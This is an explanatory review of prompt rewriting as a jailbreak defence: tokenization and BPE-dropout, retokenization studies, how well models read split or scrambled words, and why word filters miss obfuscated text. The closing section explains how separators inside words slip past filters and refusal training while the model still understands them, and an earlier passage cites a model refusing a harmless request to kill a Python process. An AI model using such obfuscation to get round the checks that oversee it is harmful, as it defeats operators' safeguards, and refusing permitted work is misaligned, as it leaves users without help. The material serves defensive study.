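# Splitting and Obfuscating Words in Prompts as a Defence

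## How a prompt reaches a model and what a separator does to it

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and passes the model a number for each one. The model computes with these numbers rather than with letters. Prompt rewriting is any change to the text, or to how the tokenizer cuts it, made between the sender and the model, even one as small as adding a hyphen in the middle of a word.

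Security researchers began studying such small changes because of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks contain strings that a search program found by trial and error, and these strings often stop working if a few characters change. An operator can use this as a defence by slightly altering every prompt before it reaches the model. Attackers can use the same kind of alteration to hide a request from safeguards while keeping it intelligible to the model. The effect depends on where in the prompt's path the alteration is made and on how the tokenizer splits the altered text.

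### The path of a prompt

A user sends the question "Where can I buy a paper lantern?" to a service with every safeguard in place. An input filter, which may be a word list, a fluency test or a classifier, checks the question first. An optional rewriter may then change the text. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model computes an answer from them. The model's own safeguard is refusal training, the part of training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. An output filter then checks the answer before the user receives it.

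Commercial services work this way. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the model's answer through classification models. OpenAI (2026), in *Path to Astra*, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as its layers against cyber abuse. It also mentions classifiers that work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts them by the same timeline, into checks before, during and after the model's processing. A check on the prompt can save money, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes in restating that scheme, because it can reject a request before the operator pays for an answer. Its weakness is that it can use only the prompt.

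The rewriter's position determines which version of the prompt the input filter checks. If an operator puts the rewriter after the filter, the filter checks the sender's original text, and only the model gets the altered version. If the sender rewrites the prompt before submitting it, the filter and the model both get the altered version, and the original never enters the system.

### Who rewrites prompts, and against what

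To break jailbreaks, operators can change how a prompt is split into tokens or change its text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried the first approach, splitting the text into smaller tokens than usual. For example, a tokenizer might keep "studying" whole, but they would feed it to the model as "study" and "ing". They reasoned that an attack string produced by a search program probably depends on one particular combination of tokens, so breaking up those tokens might disarm the string while having little effect on an ordinary sentence. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) change the text itself. Their rewriter sits between the user and the model and inserts punctuation marks at certain positions according to a fixed rule. Because it handles only text, an operator can put it in front of a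 model that runs on another company's servers.

Users rewrite prompts to hide something from an observer, who may be the company that runs the model. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Its method, which could run in a browser plug-in, goes through each word before it leaves the user's machine and randomly replaces characters with other printable ones. The method relies on the model repairing common words from context but failing on rare ones, such as a private person's surname or a phone number.

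A user, or an application acting for one, may also rewrite a prompt to avoid over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process running in the background and is refused. Their tool removes parts of the prompt step by step to isolate the smallest fragment that still triggers a refusal, here the word "kill". It then replaces that word with "terminate", and the model answers.

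One of these user-side methods replaces characters and the other replaces words. Neither inserts separators, but both alter the prompt before it reaches any safeguard. An operator who rewrites a prompt hopes it will fail if it was an attack, whereas a user who rewrites one hopes it will go through. Both parties depend on the model's ability to understand harmless text after someone has altered it.

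### How a tokenizer builds "lantern"

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way of compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, because translation systems of the time used a fixed list of whole words and had trouble with names and compounds that weren't on it.

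BPE has a learning phase and a cutting phase. In the learning phase, a program starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It adds the token to the vocabulary and appends the merge to a list. It repeats this for a chosen number of merges, which is the only setting. It never counts pairs that cross a word boundary. Tokenizers for current models do the same but start with bytes, the basic units of computer storage, instead of characters. Each plain English letter is one byte, so for those letters the starting tokens are the same.

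In the cutting phase, the tokenizer splits a new word into characters and then merges neighbours according to the list. When several merges are possible, it makes the one highest on the list, and it repeats this until no merge applies.

Suppose that the learning phase has produced a very short list of six merges. The word "lantern" then goes through these steps:

| Merge, in order of priority | The word afterwards |
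|---|---|
| (start) | l, a, n, t, e, r, n |
| l + a | la, n, t, e, r, n |
| la + n | lan, t, e, r, n |
| t + e | lan, te, r, n |
| te + r | lan, ter, n |
| ter + n | lan, tern |
| lan + tern | lantern |

Seven characters have become one token, and the model gets a single number for the whole word.

With a hyphen in the middle, as in "lan-tern", the first five merges still build "lan" and "tern". The sixth cannot apply, because the two pieces are no longer next to each other and no merge on the list involves a hyphen. The result is three tokens, "lan", "-" and "tern".

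A space in an odd place does something slightly different. In "lante rn" the tokenizer treats the two halves as separate words, and merges do not cross from one word to the next. The left half gives lan and te. The right half consists of r and n, which no merge on the list can join, so it stays in single letters. The model gets four tokens: lan, te, r, n. (The toy leaves out how a tokenizer records the space. Sennrich and colleagues put a special symbol at the end of each word; many newer tokenizers attach the space to the front of the word that follows it. Without some such device nobody could turn the tokens back into the original text.)

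A human reader easily recognises "lan-tern" as "lantern". In the model's input, three numbers replace the one for "lantern", and nothing in them links them to the original. Any connection the model makes between the token "lantern" and the pair "lan" and "tern" comes from training.

### One text, many tokenizations

An operator who controls the tokenizer can also get "lan" and "tern" without a separator. The vocabulary contains both pieces, so the operator can skip the last merge and feed the model those two tokens for the unaltered word "lantern".

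The one token sequence that a tokenizer normally produces for a text is its canonical tokenization. Any other sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the whole set down as follows. Let V be the vocabulary, V* the set of all finite sequences of tokens from V, and decode the function that joins tokens back into text. For a text x, the set of its tokenizations is

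T(x) = { t in V* : decode(t) = x }.

The canonical tokenization is one member of T(x). To list the others, Ghosh and Jyothi draw the text as a row of points, one before the first character and one after each character, and connect two points with an arrow wherever the characters between them form a token. Each route from the first point to the last is a tokenization.

The toy vocabulary allows 13 tokenizations of "lantern". One is the single token "lantern". The other 12 all have a break after "lan", because no shorter token in the vocabulary spans that point. There are three ways to split "lan" (l, a, n; la, n; lan) and four ways to split "tern" (t, e, r, n; te, r, n; ter, n; tern), which gives 3 × 4 = 12. If the vocabulary held every substring of the word, there would be 2^6 = 64 tokenizations, because the tokenizer could either cut or not cut at each of the six gaps between letters.

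Real vocabularies fall between these extremes, and the number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. Ten words with 13 tokenizations each have 13^10 combinations, about 138 billion, which all spell the same sentence.

Models are trained almost entirely on the canonical member of each set. Ghosh and Jyothi describe an ideal called tokenization invariance, in which a model f gives roughly equal outputs f(t1) and f(t2) whenever t1 and t2 both belong to T(x). Ordinary training does not impose this. Models come fairly close on many tasks in English, but a defence by retokenization relies on any difference that remains. The operator is betting that retokenization will change the model's output for an attack string but not for a normal question.

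### Random tokenizations by BPE-dropout

Operators usually produce non-canonical tokenizations with BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) designed in *BPE-Dropout* to help translation models learn how words are composed. They split words randomly during training and returned to standard BPE when the model was in use. Jain and colleagues instead applied the random splits to prompts for models that had already been trained.

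BPE-dropout keeps the list of merges and adds one random step, governed by a probability p:

1. Split the word into characters.
2. Collect every merge that is possible between neighbours at this moment.
3. Strike each of these candidates out with probability p, independently of the rest.
4. If any candidate is left, carry out the one with the highest priority and return to step 2.
5. If none is left, stop.

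With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 every word falls apart into characters.

When the algorithm returns to step 2, a dropped merge becomes a candidate again, provided there is another round. Jain and colleagues describe the method as dropping a random share of the merges during tokenization, which could be read as deleting some merges once and using only the rest. On that reading, "lantern" would stay whole only if all six of its merges escaped deletion, with probability (1 − p) to the power 6, or 53.1% at p = 0.1. The pseudocode in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* (Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki, 2024) also redraws the candidates at every step.

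At the start, "lantern" has two candidate merges, l + a and t + e. If the program drops l + a and keeps t + e, it merges t and e and then collects the candidates again, including l + a. The process ends early only if the program drops every candidate in the same round. While both halves of the word are unfinished, that means dropping two candidates at once, which has probability p². Once "lan" is complete, only one merge is available at a time, so dropping that one is enough.

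The exact probability that the word ends up whole is

(1 − p)^6 × (1 + 2p + 3p² + 4p³).

The first factor covers the six merges that must go through. The bracket accounts for detours, in which the program skips the pending merge inside "lan" and carries out one inside "tern" instead. Each detour multiplies the probability by p. Since "lan" takes two merges, k detours can fall before the first or between the two, giving k + 1 arrangements. Since "tern" takes three merges, k runs from 0 to 3. The formula yields 65.6% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.4, one of the rates that Jain and colleagues tried, it yields 11.8%, compared with 4.7% under the mistaken reading.

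The same arithmetic gives the chance of every other outcome at p = 0.1:

| Tokens | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| lantern | 65.6% |
| lan, te, r, n | 8.7% |
| lan, ter, n | 8.1% |
| lan, t, e, r, n | 8.1% |
| lan, tern | 7.3% |
| the eight other tokenizations together | 2.2% |

All 13 can occur, but five of them account for nearly all of the results. The merges in "lan" are higher on the list, so the program usually finishes that half first, and the word then breaks somewhere in "tern". Cognetta and colleagues found the same imbalance in real vocabularies. In their sample at p = 0.1, the word "tokenization" was split the usual way (to, ken, ization) 97.77% of the time.

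That number is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. The last merge is skipped with probability p, so the usual split of "tokenization" can appear in at most 90% of runs at p = 0.1. Perhaps the sampling used a lower rate or software that differs from the printed pseudocode. The evidence for uneven odds does not depend on this number, since "lantern" shows the same pattern and Cognetta and colleagues also prove that some words must have uneven odds at any p. As a defence, this method is therefore less random than it sounds, because at low rates most common words stay whole and those that break tend to break in the same few ways. Cognetta and colleagues propose drawing from all possible tokenizations with equal odds, which would leave "lantern" whole in one case out of 13. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) also draw with equal odds to test how models handle unusual tokens,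 but only from tokenizations finer than the canonical one.

### Three operations that look alike

Discussions of "splitting words" run together three operations that differ in what happens to the text and what happens to the word. The toy vocabulary, with the punctuation marks added as single tokens, keeps them apart:

| Operation | Text | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | lantern | lantern | 1 |
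| Retokenization | lantern | lan, tern | 2 |
| Retokenization into characters | lantern | l, a, n, t, e, r, n | 7 |
| Separator inside the word | lan-tern | lan, -, tern | 3 |
| Separator inside the word | lante rn | lan, te, r, n | 4 |
| Punctuation beside the word | lantern; | lantern, ; | 2 |

Retokenization changes the tokens but not the text. Decoding the tokens still gives "lantern", so a filter that works on the text finds nothing unusual. Retokenization requires access to the tokenizer, or at least an interface that accepts tokens in place of text. A person typing into a chat window has neither and can influence the tokens only by changing the characters.

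A separator inside a word changes the text, though the tokens may look like those of a retokenization. BPE-dropout splits the intact word "lantern" into lan, te, r, n in about one run out of eleven, and "lante rn" appears to give the same tokens. In a real tokenizer, however, the sequence for "lante rn" also encodes the space, so it decodes to "lante rn" and is not a member of T("lantern"). A filter that compares text with a word list gets a string that is no longer on the list.

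Punctuation beside a word also changes the text, but only around the word, so "lantern" stays whole and, in the toy example, remains a single token. The rewriter of Reš and colleagues uses this idea and can only put marks before a token, after it or around it. Real tokenizers complicate this in two ways. First, where the tokenizer attaches a space to the following word, an opening bracket before "lantern" separates the two. The tokenizer must then look up the word without its space, which can give a different token or several. Second, a mark beside a token is not always beside a word. If a tokenizer cuts "tokenization" into "to", "ken" and "ization", a mark after "ken" lands in the middle of the word.

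The distinction matters when interpreting experimental results. A finding that models handle retokenized text well is little evidence about how they handle text full of hyphens, where the model has to infer that the extra characters mean nothing. Similarly, testing a defence that puts punctuation between intact words doesn't show what happens when the words themselves are split.

### The price in tokens

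All three operations make the prompt longer. Providers commonly charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Jain and colleagues name the extra space retokenization takes up in that window as a drawback. Sennrich and colleagues had already warned against splitting text too finely. The computing time of their translation networks grew at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, and a longer sequence also increased the distance over which the network had to carry information.

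Zheng and colleagues measure the increase with a length ratio, the number of tokens after the change divided by the number in the canonical tokenization. Cutting "lantern" into characters gives a ratio of 7. BPE-dropout adds far fewer tokens. At p = 0.1, "lantern" averages 1.94 tokens by the odds given above, and the increase over running text is even smaller, because short words need few merges and have fewer places to break. Provilkov and colleagues found that sentences in languages such as English and French grew by a factor of about 1.25 at that rate. For Chinese and Japanese, they had to raise p to 0.6 to get the same growth.

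Ghosh and Jyothi report that the tokenizer of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, already breaks Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and several other languages into pieces close to single characters. Users of those languages therefore have to use long token sequences even before any defence is applied, and retokenization can hardly vary the tokens.

The designer can limit how much punctuation is inserted. Reš and colleagues cap the added material at 60% of the prompt's length in tokens, so a prompt of 100 tokens can grow to at most 160. They also subtract a penalty for length while searching for a good rule, but with their settings a prompt that uses the whole allowance loses only 0.006 points, on a scale of 0 to 10 for how fully the model complied with the harmful request. In practice only the cap limits length, because the penalty barely distinguishes a rule that adds ten tokens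 from one that adds fifty.

The extra cost comes mainly from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues observed that instruction-tuned models, those trained further to follow a user's requests, write their answers in canonical tokens even when the prompt is split into single characters. Retokenizing a short question that calls for a long answer therefore adds little to the cost. Pasting a long document into the prompt adds more, because the whole document is retokenized too.

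## How well language models understand broken-up words

Operators who rewrite every prompt need the model to still understand the harmless ones. Large instruction-tuned models mostly understand English split into unusual tokens. They do worse in many other languages, and often much worse when the rewriting adds extra characters to the text itself.

### English in unusual tokens

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test for English. They tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size) on 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Each model read the same text as canonical tokens, as randomly chosen finer tokens and as single characters. The table shows the share of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

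| Model | Random finer tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order on ordinary accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that stronger models are more robust. They also split words more or less finely, using BPE-dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and scores generally fell as the number of tokens in the prompt rose. A low dropout rate leaves most common words whole, so an operator who uses one should lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

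Performance on some tasks fell much further than the average. When words were split into single characters, Qwen lost nothing on DROP, a set of questions about a given passage, but its score on Winograd, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 72.4% to 45.8%. Random guessing would score 50% on Winograd because each question has two options, yet by the table's measure Qwen kept 63% of its performance.

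Eleven of the 20 benchmarks are multiple choice and share this problem. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, Llama's score fell from 68.2% to 44.2% when the text was split into single characters. Llama kept 65% of its original score, but only 44% if the 25 points expected from guessing are subtracted from both scores. The headline figures therefore overstate how much understanding survives, mostly for the weaker models.

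Llama did better with unusual tokens on a few tasks. Single characters can help when a task depends on letters, because a whole token hides them. Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, and its accuracy at finding words to fit a given acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. Its accuracy at matching a piece of code to a description rose from 68.6% to 82.9%.

Accuracy improved the most on arithmetic, though with a different split. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas (1, 000, 000), accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

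### Where the robustness comes from

To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Zheng and colleagues gave models from each stage prompts split into single characters. The base models wrote near-gibberish, and at best about 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Most of the improvement came with the first round of instruction tuning.

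The base models had not simply failed to understand. One of them, asked for a recipe by someone who liked to have guests, replied in garbled spelling that it was glad to hear the person enjoyed having guests at home. To separate understanding from writing, Zheng and colleagues gave a base and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B two small tests on 500 common words:

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned |
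|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given in unusual tokens | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Tell a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling | 48.2% | 55.8% |

Both versions recognised the words, but neither could reliably tell unusual tokens from a typing error on the second test, where guessing would score 50%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model, trained only to continue text in the same manner, imitates the apparent mistakes in its prompt. An instruction-tuned model writes its own response and need not copy the style of the question.

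They tested this by tuning a small base model on several versions of the same data. With a template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins, about 79% of the words in the model's output were common English words. Without a template, the figure was 7%. When the template held ordinary text cut in two instead of questions and answers, it was 18%. These results fit their explanation, which they call only plausible. If it is right, the robustness is a by-product of training for something else, and nobody designed it to preserve the model's other trained habits.

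### Rebuilding a word from its letters

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of a whole word in these states when the model received the word as separate letters. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with the entries in the model's vocabulary and checked whether the whole word was among the five best matches at any position. For the tokens l, a, n, t, e, r, n, the word to look for would be "lantern".

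Let T be the set of distinct canonical tokens in the prompt and P the set of all tokens that turn up among those best matches. The recovery score of a layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|,

the share of the original tokens that reappear. Its peak ranged from 51% to 97% across three models and four benchmarks.

To test whether the models use the word found in their hidden states, Yang and colleagues removed it. For a word such as "lantern", they replaced the hidden state h at one of its letters with h − ⟨h, w⟩w, where w is the direction that stands for the word. This takes out the part of h that points along w. Accuracy dropped sharply when they began this in the early layers but hardly changed when they began in later ones. Accuracy also fell when they blocked information from passing between the letters of a word in the early layers. The models apparently assemble words early on and then use them,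 rather than reasoning over letters throughout.

However, the recovery score is a poor predictor of accuracy loss across model families. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Part of this difference may come from when the models recover tokens, since the Llama model recovered only about a quarter of them in its early layers. Qwen also recovered short tokens more often than long ones, with 86% of two-letter tokens recovered and 39% of those with five letters or more.

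### Languages other than English

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the retokenization test in 27 languages, with six tasks and three newer or comparable models. They retokenized the whole question, including any answer options, and left only the operator's standing instructions alone. The losses were larger than the English results would suggest:

| Model | Average drop, random tokens | Average drop, single characters |
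|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

English was among the languages least affected by splitting. Qwen3-8B stayed close to its normal English accuracy at every degree of splitting, while its results in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell noticeably.

Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens the tokenizer normally uses per word. In English, a question with one more token per word had about a third of the odds of a correct answer after retokenization, with performance under the normal tokenization held constant. In Basque, the odds were only 13% lower. They report this analysis for just four languages, and it compares questions within each language, so it only weakly supports their broader claim that retokenization reduces accuracy more in more fragmented languages.

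Random retokenization seems to do less harm in the most fragmented languages, since it can hardly vary their tokens. In Kannada, which Qwen's tokenizer already cuts almost into characters, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score only from 47.4% to 44.1%. Gemma, whose tokenizer keeps larger pieces of Kannada, fell from 56.7% to 44.6%.

Models may lose accuracy on broken-up words because the prompts are longer. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi kept only tokenizations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one, and they conclude that the gap largely persists. Their numbers are less clear, because more than half of the loss disappeared. Averaged over the languages they list for tokenizations up to 5% longer, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.5%, whereas unrestricted random tokenization lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 71.8% on the same benchmark. The length-restricted tokenizations also move fewer token boundaries,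 so we can't tell from this comparison whether length or the number of moved boundaries causes the loss.

Ghosh and Jyothi also found that short-answer tasks suffered more than multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues had found the reverse, and supposed that a model writing a longer answer benefits from reading back its own canonical tokens. The short-answer tasks in Ghosh and Jyothi's multilingual study were school mathematics and copying an exact answer out of a passage, where a small misreading can make the answer wrong. Lucky guesses also limit how far multiple-choice scores can fall. Either factor could explain the difference between the two studies.

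Further training helped, but not quite in the way one would hope. Ghosh and Jyothi tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, repeating each question up to 30 times. In one version all copies had canonical tokens. In another the copies ranged from canonical tokens to single characters. Average accuracy across the languages then looked like this:

| Tuning | Canonical | Random tokens | Single characters | Drop under random tokens |
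|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

Training on the varied copies raised accuracy in every column of the results, and English training data improved the other languages too. The varied copies added three points to accuracy under random tokens, but repeating the questions in their normal form added nearly two. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation, although retokenization still caused about the same relative drop in accuracy.

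### Scrambled words

All of these experiments preserve the spelling, whereas a typing error or an inserted hyphen changes it and forces the tokenizer to split the word again. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that very different models decline along nearly the same curve when whole words are removed, but diverge when single characters change. They attribute the divergence to this retokenization, which disturbs the tokens more than removing a word does. A result about altered spelling in one model is therefore a weak guide to how other models will behave.

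*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could restore sentences from recent news after all the letters in every word had been shuffled. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, reversed 95% of the scrambling, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn its version into the original. Other models did much worse unless the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

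Cao and colleagues also asked questions about the scrambled sentences, and scored the answers in a way that allows for guessing:

(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters).

A model that gets nothing from the scrambled text scores zero, however many questions it guesses correctly. GPT-4 scored 87.8%.

Scrambled English is readable partly because so few words share the same letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, examined about 1.1 million distinct words from a large collection of British texts. Only 0.12% become indistinguishable from another word if the first and last letters stay in place, as "form" and "from" do, and 1.27% if all letters can move. Even then, the rest of the sentence usually shows which word was meant. BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, chose the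 right candidate about 97% of the time, but it was given the rest of the sentence intact, which a reader of fully scrambled text would not have.

Context appears to matter surprisingly little to how a model internally represents a scrambled word. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and compared the hidden state at the end of each scrambled word with that of the intact word, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The similarity grew from layer to layer, ending close to the maximum of 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but at only about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out all the other words in the sentence barely changed these values.

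The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues scrambled words of at least ten letters, which seldom have the same letters as another word, so models had little need of context to identify them. With shorter words such as "form" and "from", which share the same letters, only context can show which one was meant.

### Inserted characters

Separators are more relevant to prompt rewriting than scrambled letters are. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) filled exam questions with invisible characters to stop students from pasting the questions into a chatbot. They found that some models could still solve them.

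Their experiments allow a direct comparison of retokenization with insertion, because they put the same school mathematics problems to the same model, Qwen3-30B, without its option to reason at length first:

| Form of the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 94.1% |
| Single-character tokens, text unchanged | 91.4% |
| One extra character per original character | 43.4% |
| Three extra characters per original character | 2.6% |

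Splitting the text into characters lowered scores by less than 3 points, but adding one meaningless character for each real one lowered them by about 50. Adding that many characters makes this a harsher test than any practical defence, but it shows that a good result on retokenized text is weak evidence that a model can handle separators. Models also differed widely. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length, scored 94.4% on the normal problems, 88.5% with one extra character and 70.6% with three.

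Inserting fewer spaces into words can impair models more than inserting many. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces at eleven rates, from no spaces to a space between every pair of letters. They gave models two versions of a document and asked which lines one version lacked. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all from 2025, did worst at intermediate rates and partly recovered when every letter stood alone. Grok-4.1-Fast got worse more or less steadily as the rate rose.

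Tong and colleagues propose that these models can read text either as words or as letters, and that half-broken text suits neither way of reading. Two follow-up tests are consistent with this. Showing Gemini worked examples did not remove the dip, but spacing the breaks more regularly made it much shallower in ordinary prose. The idea remains a hypothesis because they could not inspect the models' internals.

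The task matters at least as much as the rate of insertion. On single mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 and Claude stayed near their best scores at every rate, and only Gemini's scores clearly dropped. A model can misread a few words of a short problem and still solve it, but to find missing lines it must compare two long texts exactly.

### Where understanding fails

Small models most clearly struggle with broken-up words. In the table below, the mathematics results come from Zhuo and colleagues and the science results from Yang and colleagues. In all of them, the text is unchanged but split into single-character tokens.

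| Model | Test | Canonical | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mathematics | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Science | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Science | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | Science | 83.5% | 25.1% |

Within a family, the larger model always held up better. Size alone is no guarantee, since the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model fell to the level of guessing among four options. Operators who run small models to save money risk the largest drop in performance if they split their prompts.

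Rare names are largely untested. Zheng and colleagues drew their word-repetition test from the 10,000 most common English words, and the names in their quiz questions tend to be famous. Models may struggle with rare names because a rare surname usually has no token of its own for the model to rebuild, and a misspelled one may be closer to a common word than to its correct spelling. Sperduti and Moreo list collisions such as "Crusoe" with "course" and "Marlon" with "normal". The ordinary word is the likelier guess in most sentences, so a model that relies on likelihood will tend to choose it over the name.

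Retokenization doesn't damage numbers, because it keeps every digit in its place, and a better grouping of digits even improved Llama's results. Altered digits are harder to repair than misspelled words. A reader can repair a misspelled word because few strings of letters are words, but every string of digits is a number, so a reader who sees 4179 can't tell that it used to be 4719. A separator keeps the digits in order but may change their meaning, since "47-19" could be one number, two numbers or a subtraction. Cao and colleagues left numerals unscrambled, so GPT-4's high scores don't show how well it handles altered digits. Even with the numerals intact, scores fell more on questions that involved arithmetic than on other kinds.

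Results for code are mixed. As mentioned above, Llama recognised a program's purpose better when the program was split into single characters. In the missing-lines test of Tong and colleagues, inserting a few spaces helped all three models with code changes, perhaps because the spaces broke up very long names such as getUserByEmailAndPassword, but inserting more hurt performance. Both tasks test whether a model recognises code. If the model has to run or edit the code, a stray space can be an error, because "usercount" is one name and "user count" is two.

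A model can usually recognise a single common word in unusual tokens without any context, and blanking out the surrounding sentence hardly affected recognition of scrambled long words. Context does matter for short words that closely resemble others, where the letters alone allow two readings. Extra text can also lower performance. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background passages before their mathematics problems, which made almost no difference on clean text. With one extra character per original character, the longest passage reduced Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 5.2%, presumably because the passage was full of extra characters too.

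### What a benchmark score measures

A high score on altered questions shows that the model extracted enough to answer them, though it may not have read every word. Someone can answer a question about the capital of France after catching only "capital" and "France", but they would need every word of a request to book a table for six people on Thursday, not Friday. Most benchmarks are more like the first example.

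AlpacaEval, one of the 20 benchmarks in the study by Zheng and colleagues, comes closer to real requests because it contains open-ended instructions. Another model judges whether the tested model responds better to the altered prompt or the normal one. If the change made no difference, the response to the altered prompt would win half the time. When prompts were split into single characters, it won 38.7% of comparisons for OLMo and 42.5% for Llama. For Qwen it won 48.2%, a difference that a user would rarely notice.

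Low scores are ambiguous as well, because a model may understand a question and fail at something else, as the base models did when they replied in garbled spelling. When Ghosh and Jyothi tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, its scores rose by more than a quarter under random tokenization. The model had often ignored the instruction on how to answer, so neither a rise nor a fall in its scores would have shown how well it understood the questions.

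An accuracy figure also doesn't show how a model goes wrong. Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3-30B's responses to the problems with one extra character per original character. In 22% of cases, the model first wrote out the problem correctly, and it then solved 93% of those. In 45%, it wrote out the problem with mistakes or omissions and answered that version, and 28% of these answers were correct. For an operator who alters harmless prompts, this may be worse than an error message, because the user receives a fluent answer to a question they didn't ask.

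## Why filters and refusals can miss what the model understands

Suppose a shop recalls a faulty lantern and doesn't want its chatbot to discuss it. The shop adds a filter that blocks any prompt containing the word "lantern". A customer types "lan-tern", which the filter doesn't match, but the model still recognises the word and answers as usual. This is a comprehension gap, where rewriting the prompt changes the safeguard's decision but not the model's understanding.

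More exactly, let x be a prompt and r(x) its rewritten version. Let m be the meaning that the model recovers from a text, and c the verdict of a checker, which may be an input filter or the model's own refusal training. A comprehension gap exists for x when

m(r(x)) = m(x), c(x) = block and c(r(x)) = allow.

Rewriting a prompt hides nothing from the checker if the checker would have allowed the original. If the model no longer understands the rewritten prompt, it can't give the answer that the checker was supposed to prevent. Rewriting can also make the checker block a prompt it would have allowed, a false alarm that leaves a harmless user without an answer.

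The argument that rewriting defeats safeguards assumes that the model still understands the altered prompt, that the checker recognises it less reliably than the model does, and that the checker's verdict decides whether the user gets an answer. There is good evidence that large models understand altered English text, but much less evidence for small models or for text with many added characters. Whether the other two assumptions hold depends on the kind of checker.

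Most studies measure only understanding or only detection. Even separate scores for both don't give the size of the gap, which is the share of altered prompts that the model understands but the filter misses. If a model understands 90% of the prompts and a filter misses 30%, the gap is between 20% and 30%, because at most 10% can be both missed and misunderstood. If the model understands only 45%, the gap could be anywhere from zero to 30%, because the model may misunderstand every prompt the filter misses.

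### Word lists and fluency tests

A separator inside a listed word defeats an exact match, but retokenization doesn't. Listing every altered spelling is impractical. "Lantern" has six gaps between its letters, and if each gap can stay empty or hold one of ten separator characters, the word has 11^6 (about 1.8 million) spellings. Looser matching creates false alarms. For example, a filter that deletes all spaces before searching will find "lantern" in "plan ternary circuits".

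Trained detectors can make similar mistakes. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) compares prompts with stored examples and combines the result with a classifier. It reports only eight errors in its own test. Seven were false alarms on harmless technical language such as "bomb calorimeter", an instrument that measures the heat of combustion, and the eighth was a missed prompt with look-alike characters. The developers then added these prompts to the stored examples, which fixes the known cases but doesn't show how the detector will handle other unusual terms.

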